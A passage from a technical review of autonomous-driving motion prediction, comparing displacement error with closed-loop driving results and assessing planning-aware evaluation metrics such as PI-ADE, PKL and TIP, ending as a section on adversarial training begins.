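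Simple formulas can also compete on accuracy when predictors use real sensor data. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) replayed more than four hours of lidar recordings from Tartu, Estonia, through a complete driving system on a laptop. The predictors had 0.4 seconds to process each update. With one forecast per pedestrian, the four learned models had average errors of 1.75 to 2.59 metres, compared with 1.61 metres for a constant-velocity formula. When GATraj, one of the four, made ten forecasts per pedestrian, the best had an error of 0.92 metres, but a planner has no way to identify the best forecast in advance.

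The test put the learned models at a disadvantage, because their training data came from other places and contained none of this detection software's errors. Zabolotnii and colleagues follow Tran and colleagues in calling their version of ADE "dynamic", but the car and the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements. The test therefore measured accuracy on a stream of real sensor data, but not the dynamics gap or any driving outcome.

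### Similar accuracy, different driving in nuPlan

Displacement error is also only weakly linked to driving performance for newer predictors. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three transformer-based models and a smaller version of each, using the single-future and contingency planners and the 50 log-replay nuPlan scenes described earlier.

| Predictor | minADE on recorded traffic | minADE while driving | nuPlan score, single-future planner | nuPlan score, contingency planner |
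|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future paths | 0 m | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.20 m | 1.18 m | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion formulas | 2.23–3.89 m | 1.52–2.93 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

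Wayformer was the most accurate learned predictor on recorded traffic, but three others had higher scores with the single-future planner. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, yet it had the best score of any learned predictor with the contingency planner. Its collision rate with that planner was 2% (one scene), compared with 8% (four scenes) for MTR. The difference is only three scenes, so MTR-Mini may not be safer.

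Across the six learned predictors, minADE on recorded traffic has a correlation with driving score of −0.61 with the single-future planner and −0.40 with the contingency planner, based on the averages in the table. Without AutoBot-Mini, the coefficients are 0.04 and −0.15.

The correlations are stronger when minADE is measured while driving, at −0.80 and −0.68. This agrees with Tran and colleagues, but the dynamics gap cannot be the whole reason, because replayed traffic never reacts to the ego vehicle. A simpler explanation is that the error and the driving score are then measured on the same difficult scenes. Researchers might therefore benefit considerably from just measuring error in situations where the car's decisions matter.

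Accuracy matters when the differences are large. The true future paths gave the highest score with both planners, and the simple formulas gave the lowest with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues report that the contingency planner's driving worsened only once the error during a run exceeded about 1.3 metres. The top 100 entries on the leaderboard of Argoverse 2, a public prediction benchmark, differ by less than 15 centimetres. Differences that small probably have little effect on driving with these planners.

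The single-future planner drove as well with the simple formulas as with MTR. It does not use the best of six predicted futures, which minADE measures. It also depends more than the contingency planner on consistency between successive forecasts. Across the learned predictors, its driving score has a correlation of −0.98 with how much the forecasts change from one to the next. The two AutoBot models strongly influence that figure, but the correlation is still −0.93 among the other four. For the contingency planner, leaving out the AutoBot models changes the correlation from −0.80 to a meaningless +0.42. The simple formulas had the steadiest forecasts, which may be why the single-future planner could make up for their inaccuracy.

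The consistency measure also has a weakness, because it divides by speed and so turns a small change for a slow road user into a large score. Slow road users probably account for much of MTR's average of 2.61, which would mean a hardly believable jump of 26 metres per cycle for a car travelling at 10 metres per second.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 technical report, provides some contrary evidence. The researchers trained models of one design and found that driving failures fell as they used more computing power for training. They conclude that performance on recorded data can be a good proxy for driving performance, and note that earlier work had compared different kinds of models. Their models choose the ego vehicle's own path, so this is not quite the same test. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), which concerns end-to-end models, likewise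 describes a relationship that holds within one family of models but not between families. The smaller models in nuPlan don't fit this pattern neatly, although 50 scenes are too few to rule it out.

### Errors that build up between plans

In two studies from 2026, the model forecasts the ego vehicle's motion and the simulated car follows that forecast, with no separate planner. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, compared two ways of training such a model. In standard training, the model learns to make one six-second prediction from a recorded position. In closed-loop training, it also follows its own prediction for two seconds, predicts again from its new position, and learns to return to the recorded path.

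They then tested both versions in nuScenes with different intervals between predictions. All other road users were replayed from logs in both training and testing.

| Time between predictions | Collisions, standard training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off-road, standard training | Off-road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds (one prediction) | 2.97% | 2.96% | 1.02% | 0.95% |
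| 2 seconds | 2.49% | 2.38% | 1.13% | 0.86% |
| 0.5 seconds | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |

Since the car follows the predicted path, the off-road figures here concern the ego vehicle itself.

The two versions perform almost identically on a single long prediction, with minADEs of 1.14 and 1.15 metres and miss rates of 50% and 51%, so a standard benchmark would give no reason to prefer either one. But when they predict every half second, the standard version leaves the road three times as often as the other.

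With half-second predictions, the collision rates are the same for the first 1.5 seconds, then differ by 1.7 percentage points by the end of the six seconds. Each prediction starts from a position that earlier errors have shifted slightly. The standard version has never had to recover from such a position, so its errors accumulate.

Closed-loop training also lowered the off-road rate on two other datasets. At half-second intervals, the rate fell from 22.3% to 8.6% on DeepScenario, which contains dense junctions, and from 16.7% to 15.1% on Argoverse 2. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on Argoverse 2 because it records ten positions per second instead of two, which may reduce the standard model's drift.

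Replanning more often therefore made the standard model worse, whereas Cao and colleagues found fewer crashes with replanning than with a single plan. The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues' planners had lane centres or a cost function to bring the car back on course, so each new plan could correct the last one's error. A model that imitates recorded driving can rely only on what it learned, and replanning can do harm if each plan inherits the last one's error.

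Yadav and Meisen (2026) had similar results in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, with six intervals instead of three. At one busy Frankfurt junction, the standard model's collision rate was 1.4% with a single prediction and 14.0% with predictions at half-second intervals. With closed-loop training, the rates were 1.3% and 5.8%. In nuScenes, closed-loop training lowered collisions by 27% at one-second intervals, while the distance from the recorded path stayed about the same. Displacement error therefore did not reflect this improvement, even though it was measured while driving.

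This second study tested its model with log replay but trained it with a mixture of replayed and simulated traffic. Yadav and Meisen describe the simulated traffic as reactive and report that it helped the model learn to negotiate with other drivers. *Rectify, Don't Regret* reports the same collision figures for simulated traffic at the three intervals the papers share, but says the simulated cars largely repeated their recorded paths because the simulation gave them their recorded destinations. This more cautious interpretation is probably safer, so neither study shows how these models would behave among drivers who respond to them.

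### What the average leaves out

ADE gives every road user the same weight. Suppose ten cars surround the ego vehicle and a predictor has an error of 1 metre for each. If the error for the car directly ahead rises to 4 metres, the average rises only to 1.3 metres. A predictor with an error of 1.3 metres for every car has the same ADE but may cause no trouble. The correlations support this concern, since ADE tracked the driving score more closely with both planners when it was calculated only for the closest road users.

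ADE also leaves out the direction of an error, so it cannot distinguish a prediction that wrongly puts an obstacle in the vehicle's path from one that wrongly shows the path as clear. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) criticizes such measures in general for not accounting for how prediction errors affect the planner's output, and several researchers have proposed alternatives that include the plan.

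ADE also doesn't reflect when an error occurs. A 3-metre error in the first three of twelve positions gives an ADE of 0.75 metres, and so does a 3-metre error in the last three. The early error affects the next second and a half of driving, whereas a car that replans every half second will have made about ten new forecasts before it reaches the time of the late one. The final displacement error (FDE) is even more misleading, because it is 0 metres for the early error and 3 metres for the late one.

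ADE also scores each forecast separately, so successive forecasts that are all 1 metre too far left have the same ADE as forecasts that alternate between 1 metre left and 1 metre right. The alternating error is the flickering described earlier, which may make the ride jerkier but could be less dangerous than a steady error.

None of these studies attacked a predictor, so they cannot show how much harm an adversarial error does. The displacement errors of the learned predictors in nuPlan differed by only about 0.3 metres during driving, whereas the attack by Cao and colleagues added 1.56 metres to the ADE of AgentFormer with a map. The datasets and scoring differ, but that increase is much larger than the differences in accuracy that hardly mattered in nuPlan. An attack also concentrates its error on one car and, in replanning runs, tries to maintain it over several forecasts, so each metre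 could do more harm than a metre of ordinary error spread across a scene. However, an attack that maximises only ADE may push the forecast in a direction that does not affect the plan.

Small differences in ADE under attack, such as the 19 centimetres between AgentFormer and Trajectron++ with maps, are therefore a poor basis for choosing a predictor.

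## Metrics that measure prediction errors by their effect on the plan

Displacement error correlates only loosely with driving performance, so several researchers have tried to design metrics that account for the plan. Some weight each road user's prediction error by how much the plan depends on that road user. Others run a planner on the true information and again on the estimated information, then compare the two plans. Both approaches separate harmless errors from dangerous ones in well-chosen examples, but there is little evidence that either can predict crashes.

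### Weighting errors by planning sensitivity

Ivanovic and Pavone set out four requirements for a planning-aware metric. It should distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones of the same size, work without reference to any particular planner, be quick enough for large datasets, and be easy to interpret. To avoid relying on one planner, they use only a cost function, because many planners can minimise the same cost.

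Their cost is a weighted sum of features such as distance from the lane centre and closeness to other cars:

$$c = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i .$$

The weights $\theta_i$ come from recorded human driving through a method called inverse optimal control. It assumes that people drive in a way that roughly minimises some cost, and it looks for the weights that make the recorded driving close to the best available. The next step is to find out how much the cost depends on each forecast. If the predicted positions $\hat{y}_a$ of road user $a$ shift by a small amount $\Delta$, the cost changes by about $\nabla_{\hat{y}_a}c\cdot\Delta$. The length of that gradient,

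$$g_a = \lVert\nabla_{\hat{y}_a}c\rVert,$$

is the planning sensitivity, the largest change in cost per metre of shift. Ivanovic and Pavone then use the sensitivities to weight an ordinary error measure $M_a$. With $N$ road users, one version is

$$\text{PI-}M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a}\left(1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_b g_b}\right)M_a .$$

PI stands for "planning-informed". If $M$ is the average displacement error (ADE), the result is called PI-ADE. The final displacement error (FDE), miss rate and off-road rate also have PI versions.

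A scene with two other cars shows the effect. One car is irrelevant to the plan and has a prediction error of 4 metres, and the other is crucial and has an error of 1 metre. The ADE is 2.5 metres, and it is still 2.5 metres if the errors change places. With weights of 0.05 for the irrelevant car and 0.95 for the crucial one, the scores are

$$0.05\times4+0.95\times1=1.15 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05\times1+0.95\times4=3.85 \text{ metres}.$$

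The formula above separates the two cases less sharply because it adds 1 to each share. It gives 3.08 metres in the first case and 4.43 in the second, so the dangerous error raises the score by 44% instead of more than tripling it. No road user can therefore count more than twice as much as another, and in a crowded scene, an error on the crucial car can still have little effect on the average. If that car is one of 20 and its error rises from 1 metre to 4 while the others stay at 1, the ADE rises by 15% and the PI-ADE by only 28%.

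#### The cost function for nuScenes

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, learned a cost function from 128 nuScenes scenes. Its six terms cover distance from the lane centre, heading relative to the lane, distance to the goal, control effort, current closeness to other road users, and expected closeness to their predicted positions. In scenes not used for fitting, the paths that minimised this cost differed from the human driver's by at most 0.59 metres in one direction and 0.66 metres in the other, averaged over scenes. Without the prediction term, the differences were 0.63 and 0.70 metres.

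The forecasts improved the match by only about 4 centimetres. The learned weight on closeness to predicted positions was 0.24, compared with 11.87 for closeness to current positions. One explanation is that the two measures of closeness are usually correlated in ordinary driving, when few cars are about to do anything surprising. A cost function learned from uneventful driving may be unreliable in the unusual moments when a bad forecast causes a crash.

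The weights learned from human driving have no effect on the score in the version of PI-ADE given above. The forecasts appear only in the last of the six terms, so that term's weight multiplies every road user's sensitivity equally and cancels when the sensitivities are converted to shares. The weights would matter under another scheme that Ivanovic and Pavone suggest, which applies an exponential function to the sensitivities first. Read literally, the last term also includes only the road user with the smallest expected distance, which would give everyone else a sensitivity of zero. But Ivanovic and Pavone's illustrations show whole groups of pedestrians with high sensitivities, so their software probably handles each person separately.

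The illustrations look sensible. A merging vehicle, a jaywalker and people about to use a crossing have the highest sensitivities, while pedestrians on the pavement score low even when they are closest to the car. When Ivanovic and Pavone sorted Trajectron++'s forecasts by sensitivity, its most probable predictions were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan. This is encouraging for Trajectron++ in normal traffic, but an attacker can choose to act as one of those vehicles.

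According to the paper's abstract, the new metrics give a better estimate of how a model performs when a car drives with it. The paper's experiments don't test this, because they don't compare scores with collisions or any other driving outcome.

### How a derivative can hide a dangerous error

The sensitivity depends on where the forecast places the other car. This creates a problem with false clearances, which hide a real conflict.

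The collision terms in the first, simplified experiment are Gaussian humps, which are high when two vehicles are close and fall smoothly to zero with distance. For a hump 2 metres wide, the cost at distance $d$ and its slope are

$$\varphi(d)=e^{-d^2/8}, \qquad |\varphi'(d)|=\frac{d}{4}\,e^{-d^2/8}.$$

If the other car will actually pass 2 metres from the ego vehicle, the slope at that distance is 0.30. If the forecast wrongly puts it 6 metres away, the slope at the forecast distance is 0.017, about 18 times smaller. The error is dangerous because it makes the other car seem far away, which is also why it gets little weight. At $d=0$ the slope is zero because the top of the hump is flat, so a forecast of a direct hit would have no sensitivity.

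The same thing happens in Ivanovic and Pavone's own example, in which another vehicle approaches head-on. Two forecasts have the same ADE, but one veers into the ego vehicle's path and the other steers away from it. The sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the path the vehicle really took. The weight here is

$$1+\max(0,\;g_{\text{forecast}}-g_{\text{true}}),$$

which is 1.33 for the forecast that veers in and 1 for the one that steers away. (They describe the first score as 25% higher, but it is 33% higher.) Under this rule, a forecast that makes an oncoming vehicle look less threatening than it is never receives extra weight.

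Computing the gradient at both the forecast and the true future, and using the larger value, would partly solve this problem. The score could then reflect a conflict that the forecast hides, but it would still miss the conflict if the gradient were near zero at both points.

### Planning-aware scores under attack

Cao and colleagues report PI scores for attacked predictors, which is unusual. The table shows these scores before and after the strongest version of their attack.

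| Predictor | PI-ADE | PI-FDE | PI miss rate | PI off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.38 → 2.05 m | 2.76 → 3.81 m | 20.5% → 32.9% | 22.8% → 29.0% |
| AgentFormer without map | 1.46 → 2.24 m | 3.76 → 5.91 m | 26.8% → 34.3% | 30.3% → 41.3% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.42 → 2.11 m | 2.81 → 3.85 m | 26.5% → 37.8% | 25.6% → 32.7% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.76 → 2.46 m | 3.20 → 4.26 m | 30.9% → 41.2% | 44.0% → 53.7% |

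Most of these scores rose proportionally less than the ordinary ones. Each cell in the next table gives the rise in the ordinary score, then the rise in its PI version.

| Predictor | ADE, PI-ADE | FDE, PI-FDE | Miss rate, PI version | Off-road rate, PI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 85%, 49% | 51%, 38% | 56%, 60% | 121%, 27% |
| AgentFormer without map | 73%, 53% | 25%, 57% | 42%, 28% | 82%, 36% |
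| Trajectron++ with map | 70%, 49% | 109%, 37% | 63%, 43% | 101%, 28% |
| Trajectron++ without map | 70%, 40% | 87%, 33% | 87%, 33% | 85%, 22% |

The figures are averages over all scenes, so they cannot establish that ADE exaggerates the harm and PI-ADE corrects it. A good measure of harm should rise sharply in the scenes where the ego vehicle crashes and very little in the others, and an average does not show whether either metric does this. Cao and colleagues do not compare either set of scores with their crash counts.

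Some of the smaller percentage rises are also due only to higher starting scores. AgentFormer's off-road rate with a map rose by 5.7 percentage points, from 4.7%. Its PI version's rate rose by slightly more, 6.2 points, but from 22.8%, so its percentage rise is much smaller.

Two other explanations for a smaller increase in PI-ADE are harder to rule out. Because the attack doesn't use the plan, some of the error probably falls where the ego vehicle would never go. The attack can also change the metric's weights. If it moves a forecast away from the ego vehicle, the sensitivity may fall while the danger rises, so the smaller increase could mean that the metric failed to capture the harm. Researchers could separate these effects by repeating the calculation with every weight fixed at its value for the true future.

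Cao and colleagues must also have used a different weighting from the one given earlier. That weighting never produces a PI-ADE below the ADE for the same road users, but AgentFormer's PI-ADE before the attack was 1.38 metres and its ADE was 1.83 metres. Their paper does not state the formula, so other researchers cannot easily reproduce the scores or compare them with their own.

The PI scores change the comparison between predictors. When both used maps and were under attack, Trajectron++ had an FDE 2.81 metres higher than AgentFormer's, but its PI-FDE was only 0.04 metres higher. AgentFormer had a higher ADE than Trajectron++ but a lower PI-ADE. If the weights are right, most of Trajectron++'s extra final error came from predictions for road users who had little effect on the plan.

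Cao and colleagues also use planning sensitivity to check that an altered path still represents the same driving behaviour. They measured how much the alteration changed the attacking car's influence on the plans of road users within 5 metres. The average change was 1.34 for their attack and 2.33 for the older attack by Zhang and colleagues. This suggests that the altered driving in Cao's attack is less disruptive in itself, but the scale has no natural units, so it is hard to say whether 1.34 is small.

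### Replacing one true path at a time

McAllister and colleagues avoid derivatives by running the planner. As McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) explain in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, their method first gives the planner everyone's true future path and records the controls it chooses. It then replaces the path of one road user, $n$, with a prediction and runs the planner again. Repeating this for $K$ sampled predictions gives the weight

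$$w_n = \max_{k\le K}\ \big\lVert\,\pi(y)-\pi(\hat{y}_n^k,\,y_{-n})\,\big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\pi$ is the planner and $y_{-n}$ stands for the true paths of everyone else. The predictor then trains to make the true paths as probable as possible, with each road user's contribution multiplied by its weight:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_n w_n \log q_\theta(y_n\mid x).$$

Here $q_\theta(y_n\mid x)$ is the probability the predictor gives to the true path $y_n$ after observing the past $x$.

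Taking the maximum lets a rare but serious possibility determine the weight. If one of ten predicted paths makes the planner brake at 3 metres per second squared and the other nine change nothing, the weight is 3, whereas averaging would give 0.3. The method also works with planners that have no useful derivatives, such as rule-based ones.

McAllister and colleagues tested it in CARLA on a 200-metre stretch of road beside busy pavements, where pedestrians sometimes stepped out to cross. The ego vehicle could change its speed but not steer around anyone. They did 100 runs with each predictor.

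| How the predictor was trained | Collisions | ADE | Control error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 2.09 m | 0.59 | 9.97 m/s |
| Largest change in controls as weight | 1 | 2.14 m | 0.55 | 9.46 m/s |
| Average change in controls as weight | 7 | 2.29 m | 0.58 | 8.86 m/s |
| Gradient at the forecast as weight | 4 | 1.98 m | 0.60 | 9.53 m/s |
| Gradient at the true path as weight | 9 | 2.00 m | 0.60 | 9.74 m/s |
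| Matching the controls only | 14 | 3.48 m | 0.63 | 10.45 m/s |
| Samples from the true pedestrian model | 2 | 1.58 m | 0.51 | 10.54 m/s |

The control error is the difference between the controls the planner chooses with true paths and those it chooses with predicted paths. (The last row involves no training, because the predictor draws its forecasts from the program that moves the pedestrians.)

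The best version reduced collisions from 11 to 1 even though its ADE was slightly worse. If the runs are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 200 experiments. The ego vehicle drove 5% slower, which may have helped a little, but the version that averaged the changes drove even slower and hit seven pedestrians. Gradient weights led to 4 collisions, but the difference between 1 and 4 is too small to show that one method is better.

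Training the predictor only to reproduce the right controls led to the most collisions, and even the control error was higher than with ordinary training. Apparently the predictor still needs to learn how people move, and the plan is more useful for showing which people deserve the most attention.

McAllister and colleagues also trained a different network that learned its weights by imitating the planner, without having to run it. Collisions fell only from 11 to 9.

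These results allow a rough test of whether a plan-based score tracks crashes. Across all nine predictors, collisions correlate at 0.78 with control error and 0.74 with ADE, based on the published averages. Without the predictor that had by far the highest ADE, the coefficients are 0.76 and 0.60. Control error has the slightly stronger correlation in both cases, but nine predictors tested on one road with one planner are far too few to establish an advantage.

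Replacing one path at a time can also miss combined errors. If the ego vehicle can pass an obstacle on either side, a false forecast that blocks one side may hardly affect the plan, but two that block both sides stop the car. The control error includes such combinations because it uses all the forecasts at once, but it does not show which forecast was responsible.

### Comparing whole plans

The planning KL-divergence (PKL) also compares plans, but it was designed for object detectors, the software that finds cars and people in sensor data. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to plan from a map and the objects around the car during the previous two seconds. The network outputs probabilities for where the ego vehicle will be at each quarter of a second over the next four seconds. PKL measures how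 much these probabilities change when the detector's objects replace the true ones:

$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\ \Vert\ p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\Vert Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the ego vehicle's future position, $o^*$ the true objects and $\hat{o}$ the detected ones. The sum is zero if the two plans are identical, and it grows as the second plan assigns lower probability to positions that are likely under the first.

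For normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence has a simple form. If the mean position shifts by $m$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{m^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the plan shifts by 1 metre and the planner's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the score is $1/(2\times0.25)=2$ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A 2-metre shift gives 8 nats. If the planner is less certain, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a 1-metre shift gives only 0.5 nats. The score therefore depends on the planner's confidence as well as on how far the plan moves, so the same detector can score worse when paired with a more confident planner.

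Philion and colleagues tested whether PKL matches people's sense of danger. They added noise to the true objects in 75 scenes and chose pairs of errors that PKL ranked differently from the nuScenes detection score, a hand-designed accuracy measure. Of 730 responses from online workers, 79% matched PKL's ranking of which errors were more dangerous. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

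#### What PKL rewards across a whole benchmark

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), Guo, Caesar and colleagues, including Philion and Fidler, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The ranking by PKL closely followed the ranking by mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.47 among the best entries. So PKL adds little for telling good detectors from bad ones, but it could change which of the good ones ranks first.

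PKL scores also varied with the traffic in ways that accuracy did not. For the leading detector, accuracy fell from 0.65 across all scenes to 0.39 at night, but PKL, for which lower is better, improved from 0.65 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because the roads are emptier. PKL was worst when the ego vehicle was moving below 4 metres per second and much better at 10 to 12, although a crash at the higher speed would be far more serious. These patterns make sense for a measure of how much a plan changes, but they show that PKL does not measure how severe the consequences could be.

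Adding more false cars does not always raise PKL. Guo and colleagues placed false cars in a ring 3 metres from the ego vehicle, and PKL was 199 with five cars, 217 with ten and 179 with thirty. They suggest that the planner looks for a way through a few cars but stays put when there are many. Once it stays put, more errors hardly change the plan.

#### Using PKL for prediction

In its original form, PKL would give a perfect score under the attacks in this field. The attacker really drives the altered path, so the detected objects match the true ones and the divergence is zero. The error arises later, in the forecast, which the PKL planner does not take as input.

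A version for prediction would need a planner that takes future paths as input. It could then compare the plan based on the true futures, $y$, with the plan based on the predicted ones, $\hat{y}$:

$$\sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid y)\ \Vert\ p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid\hat{y})\big).$$

The planner would also have to accept several futures with probabilities, since many predictors output them. Choosing a reference to compare the forecast against is harder. A planner given the one future that happened can drive close to another car without allowing for other outcomes, whereas a sensible planner working from a forecast would leave room for the car to turn. The metric would count any difference between the two plans against the forecast, even if no better forecast was possible at the time. For attacks, a fairer reference might be the forecast made from the unaltered path, provided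 the car's later motion is nearly the same in both cases.

### Scoring errors by the planner's own utility

In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) argue that a change of plan is a poor measure of harm. A small error in a traffic cone's position may alter the route only slightly but lead to a collision, while a long detour around a falsely detected cone may only delay the vehicle. Switching between two equally good routes around an obstacle also changes the plan a great deal without causing harm.

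Their method, which they call TIP after the paper's title, uses the scores the planner gives to its candidate plans. Write $EU_p(a)$ for the expected utility of plan $a$ if the planner knows the true situation $p$, and $EU_q(a)$ for its expected utility given the estimated situation $q$. If $a^*$ is the best plan in the true situation, then

$$\text{TIP}=\min_a\Big\{\big[EU_q(a^*)-EU_q(a)\big]-\big[EU_p(a^*)-EU_p(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

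The first bracket is the apparent advantage of the best plan over an alternative, and the second is its true advantage. TIP is the largest drop from the true to the apparent advantage across all alternatives, so it is zero for harmless errors and negative otherwise.

In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide drives down the middle of a road, and a cone stands safely to one side. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the car misses the cone and −10 if it hits it, and hard braking always has a utility of −5. Driving on is actually better by 5. If the car's perception wrongly places the cone in its way, braking appears better by 5, so TIP is −10. If the car's perception instead moves the cone to another safe position, neither utility changes, so TIP is zero.

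Li and Yang then compared two cars travelling at 14 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle that the detector had missed. For a car that brakes gently for comfort and needs about 30 metres to stop, the TIP score was worst when the missed vehicle was 30 metres away. At 20 or 25 metres the crash was unavoidable even with perfect detection, so the missed detection made less difference. PKL scores were worse for closer misses in every case. TIP seems more useful for judging a predictor, because it gives the most weight to crashes that a better forecast could have prevented.

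Ten drivers also compared pairs of real scenes on which the metrics disagreed. They agreed with TIP over PKL 61% of the time and over the nuScenes detection score 82% of the time. Li and Yang both worked for QCraft, whose planner they used.

TIP was also built for perception, but it should be easier to adapt to prediction than PKL. Planners of this kind already score each candidate plan against predicted paths, so $p$ can contain the true future paths and $q$ the predictor's output. But the method needs access to the utility function and the candidate plans, which companies rarely publish.

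### The measures on the same mistake

The earlier example of a planner with three options shows how these measures differ. Braking hard costs 50, leaving the road costs 40, and keeping the lane costs 100 times the collision probability. In the table, the slope is the derivative of the cost of keeping the lane. The extra cost is the cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best plan, both calculated by the planner's cost function with the true collision probability.

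| True probability | Predicted probability | Chosen plan | Slope | Did the plan change? | TIP | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.39 | Keep the lane | 100 | No | −34 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | Leave the road | 100 | Yes | −36 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | Leave the road | 100 | Yes | −55 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Keep the lane | 100 | Yes | −55 | 20 |

Sensitivity weights cannot detect the change of plan between predicted probabilities of 0.39 and 0.41, because the slope is the same at both. McAllister and colleagues similarly object that a local derivative is a poor guide when the planner responds very differently elsewhere in the range of predictions. Comparing the plans detects the change, but it gives the same result for 0.41 as for 0.60 and would give no warning at 0.39. TIP gives a warning at 0.39, but its value barely changes when the car leaves the road.

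The extra cost comes closest to measuring the harm done, at least as the planner's own cost function defines harm. Its serious weakness is that a dangerous plan will have a low extra cost if the cost function gives safety too little weight. If this planner's penalty for leaving the road were only 10, most needless departures would score as minor errors.

All plan-based scores depend to some degree on the planner. Li and Yang advise comparing TIP scores only if they come from the same, well-tested planner. Ivanovic and Pavone object to PKL because a poor score may come from the planner rather than the detector. Their learned cost function reduces the problem, but only by assuming that one set of human preferences can stand in for every planner. Dependence on the planner may even be desirable in an attack study, because a forecast that sends one car off the road may have no effect on another,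 and a company needs to know what would happen to its own car.

#### What a single moment leaves out

These scores hold the traffic fixed, so they leave out the dynamics gap that Tran and colleagues described. Philion and colleagues assume in their derivation that nobody reacts to new events during the four-second plan, and McAllister and colleagues assume that pedestrians do not anticipate what the ego vehicle will do.

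Each score also describes a single plan, but the ego vehicle replans repeatedly. In the earlier false-clearance example, the car could avoid a crash after bad forecasts in three consecutive planning cycles, but not four. Four bad forecasts spread over a minute would have the same average score as four consecutive ones but would probably not cause a crash. The average therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can sustain an error. Researchers could report the longest run of harmful forecasts alongside the average without needing a new simulator.

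### Measuring the outcome directly

The alternative is to let the simulated car drive and count collisions and off-road departures. This requires no theory about which prediction errors matter. The counts include the effects of replanning and, if the simulated traffic reacts to the car, of feedback between them. They still depend on the planner and the simulated traffic.

The main disadvantage of collisions as a metric is that they are rare. Researchers would need about 1,050 scenes with the attack and another 1,050 different scenes without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the collision rate from 5% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. Cao and colleagues had 150. Using the same scenes in both conditions could reduce the number needed, but probably not to 150.

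Time to collision gives more information about each run because it can show that an attack made driving more dangerous even if nobody crashed. It is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres per second has 4 seconds. If an attack makes the car in front brake so that the same 20-metre gap closes at 10 metres per second, the time falls to 2 seconds. The measure misses some dangers. A car following 2 metres behind another at exactly the same speed has no time to collision because the gap isn't closing, and the measure doesn't detect a car leaving the road.

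In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) propose a compromise that checks whether the PKL planner's most probable path overlaps the true position of any vehicle during the next four seconds. This takes much less computation than a full simulation and gives a direct sign of danger. They acknowledge that an overlap might not lead to a crash, since the car could replan or the other driver could react.

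An experiment by Ceccarelli and Montecchi shows why a separate safety check is useful. They made a detector keep every object that would be critical if it were real, however low its confidence. In one scene, this restored a bus that the detector had discarded, and the planned path became visibly safer. But across ten nuScenes sequences, the best average PKL with this method was 81.4, slightly worse than the original 79.0, because the car also changed its plan for objects that did not exist. They conclude that PKL does not indicate whether a path is safe, and that proposals for safety-aware detection metrics rarely demonstrate an improvement in safety.

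The same gap is visible across the measures in this section.

| Measure | Designed for | What it needs | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI metrics | Prediction and detection | A cost function with derivatives | Plausible weights in example scenes |
| Largest change in controls | Training predictors | A planner that can run many times | 1 collision instead of 11 in 100 runs |
| PKL | Object detection | A planner that outputs probabilities | 79% agreement with online workers |
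| TIP | Perception | Utilities and candidate plans | 61% agreement with drivers, against PKL |

Only the control-aware weights have been linked to collisions, in an experiment that tested them as a way to train a predictor. No experiment described here, including that one, tested whether a high score on a given forecast means that a crash is likely.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could run an attacked predictor through several hundred scenes, score every forecast with each metric, and check which metric best separates the scenes that end in a crash from the rest. Repeating the runs without the attack would show whether the same metric also works for ordinary errors. Researchers could also repeat the test with a second planner to see how much the result depends on the planner used.

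## What robust training and run-time checks change downstream

A defence also tests whether bad forecasts cause the crashes in the simulator experiments. It changes the predictor while the planner, the map and the recorded traffic stay the same, so fewer collisions would suggest that the forecasts caused the crashes. Researchers have proposed several defences since 2022, but they measured only prediction error for most of them.

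### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training gives the predictor perturbed paths while it is still learning. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_\theta(X+\delta,\,Y),$$

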